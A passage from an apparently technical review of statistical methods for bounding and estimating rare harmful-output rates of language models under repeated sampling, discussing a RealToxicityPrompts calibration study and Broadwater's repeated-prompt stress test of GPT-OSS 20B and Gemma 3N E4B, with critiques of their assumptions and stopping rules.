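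The test used 99,442 sentence openings from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset. Llama 3.2 1B completed them, and a classifier labelled toxic completions. Coverage stayed close to 90% at every budget and varied little over five runs. Without calibration, the bounds were too cautious. A simpler allocation gave invalid and erratic bounds at small budgets. The study needed about 30 million responses, including about 25 million to train the predictor.

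The guarantee holds even if successive responses to a prompt depend on one another, but it requires new prompts to come from the same distribution as the old ones, and it treats the classifier's labels as the truth. The evaluator must also fix each prompt's number of attempts before seeing any responses, which rules out the adaptive schemes used for suite scores. Most importantly, the 90% is an average over prompts, so the bounds could fail for nearly all prompts of one dangerous kind if they hold for the rest. Davidov and colleagues warn against assuming that the 90% applies to a group of prompts selected for having the highest bounds.

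A 90% lower bound on the number of attempts until the first failure is also far below the average. If a prompt fails independently with probability 1 in 1,000 on each attempt, the highest valid bound is about 106 attempts, because the first failure comes sooner about 10% of the time. The researchers capped their bounds below 2,400 attempts, which corresponds to a failure rate of about 1 in 23,000, so the bounds can't distinguish between rates lower than that.

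### Repeating a fixed set of prompts

Broadwater's *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) takes the most direct approach, which is to run the same prompts many times. The test used about 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories, and four models. Each prompt got 100 trials at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8.

With three trials per prompt at temperature 0, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3N E4B had nearly equal safety scores, 0.989 and 0.978. With 100 trials, their failure rates were far apart, and the gap depended on what counted as a failure:

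| Definition of failure | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3N E4B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 1.3% | 5.4% | 4.2 |
| Also no explicit refusal | 1.7% | 19.5% | 11.4 |
| Also incoherent text | 7.8% | 19.5% | 2.5 |

The depth of sampling, to which Broadwater attributes the contrast, can't fully explain it, because more trials make an average more precise without systematically raising or lowering it. Scoring the 100-trial labels by the rule used for the three-trial test gives Gemma 0.876, ten points below its three-trial score. With 270 independent responses, chance would typically account for less than two points. Something else must have differed between the two tests, perhaps the judging or the way the models were served. Extra trials do reveal which prompts fail occasionally, and for every model the share of prompts with no failures was lower in the 100-trial test.

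Broadwater estimates the number of incidents in deployment by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries, which gives about 19,500 per 100,000 for Gemma. This calculation doesn't assume independent trials, but it does assume that the deployed model receives the same mix of prompts as in the test. The test prompts came in equal numbers from categories of risk, so the estimate applies to 100,000 prompts of that kind, not to ordinary traffic.

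The method requires no assumptions about the tail because it doesn't extrapolate into it. A prompt with no failures in 100 trials adds zero to the total, although its true failure rate could be as high as 3%. Broadwater found that estimates settled after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt and suggests stopping once they do. This rule is dangerous for rare failures because a prompt that fails once in 1,000 attempts has a 95% chance of showing no failures in 50 trials, and its estimate would then look settled at zero.
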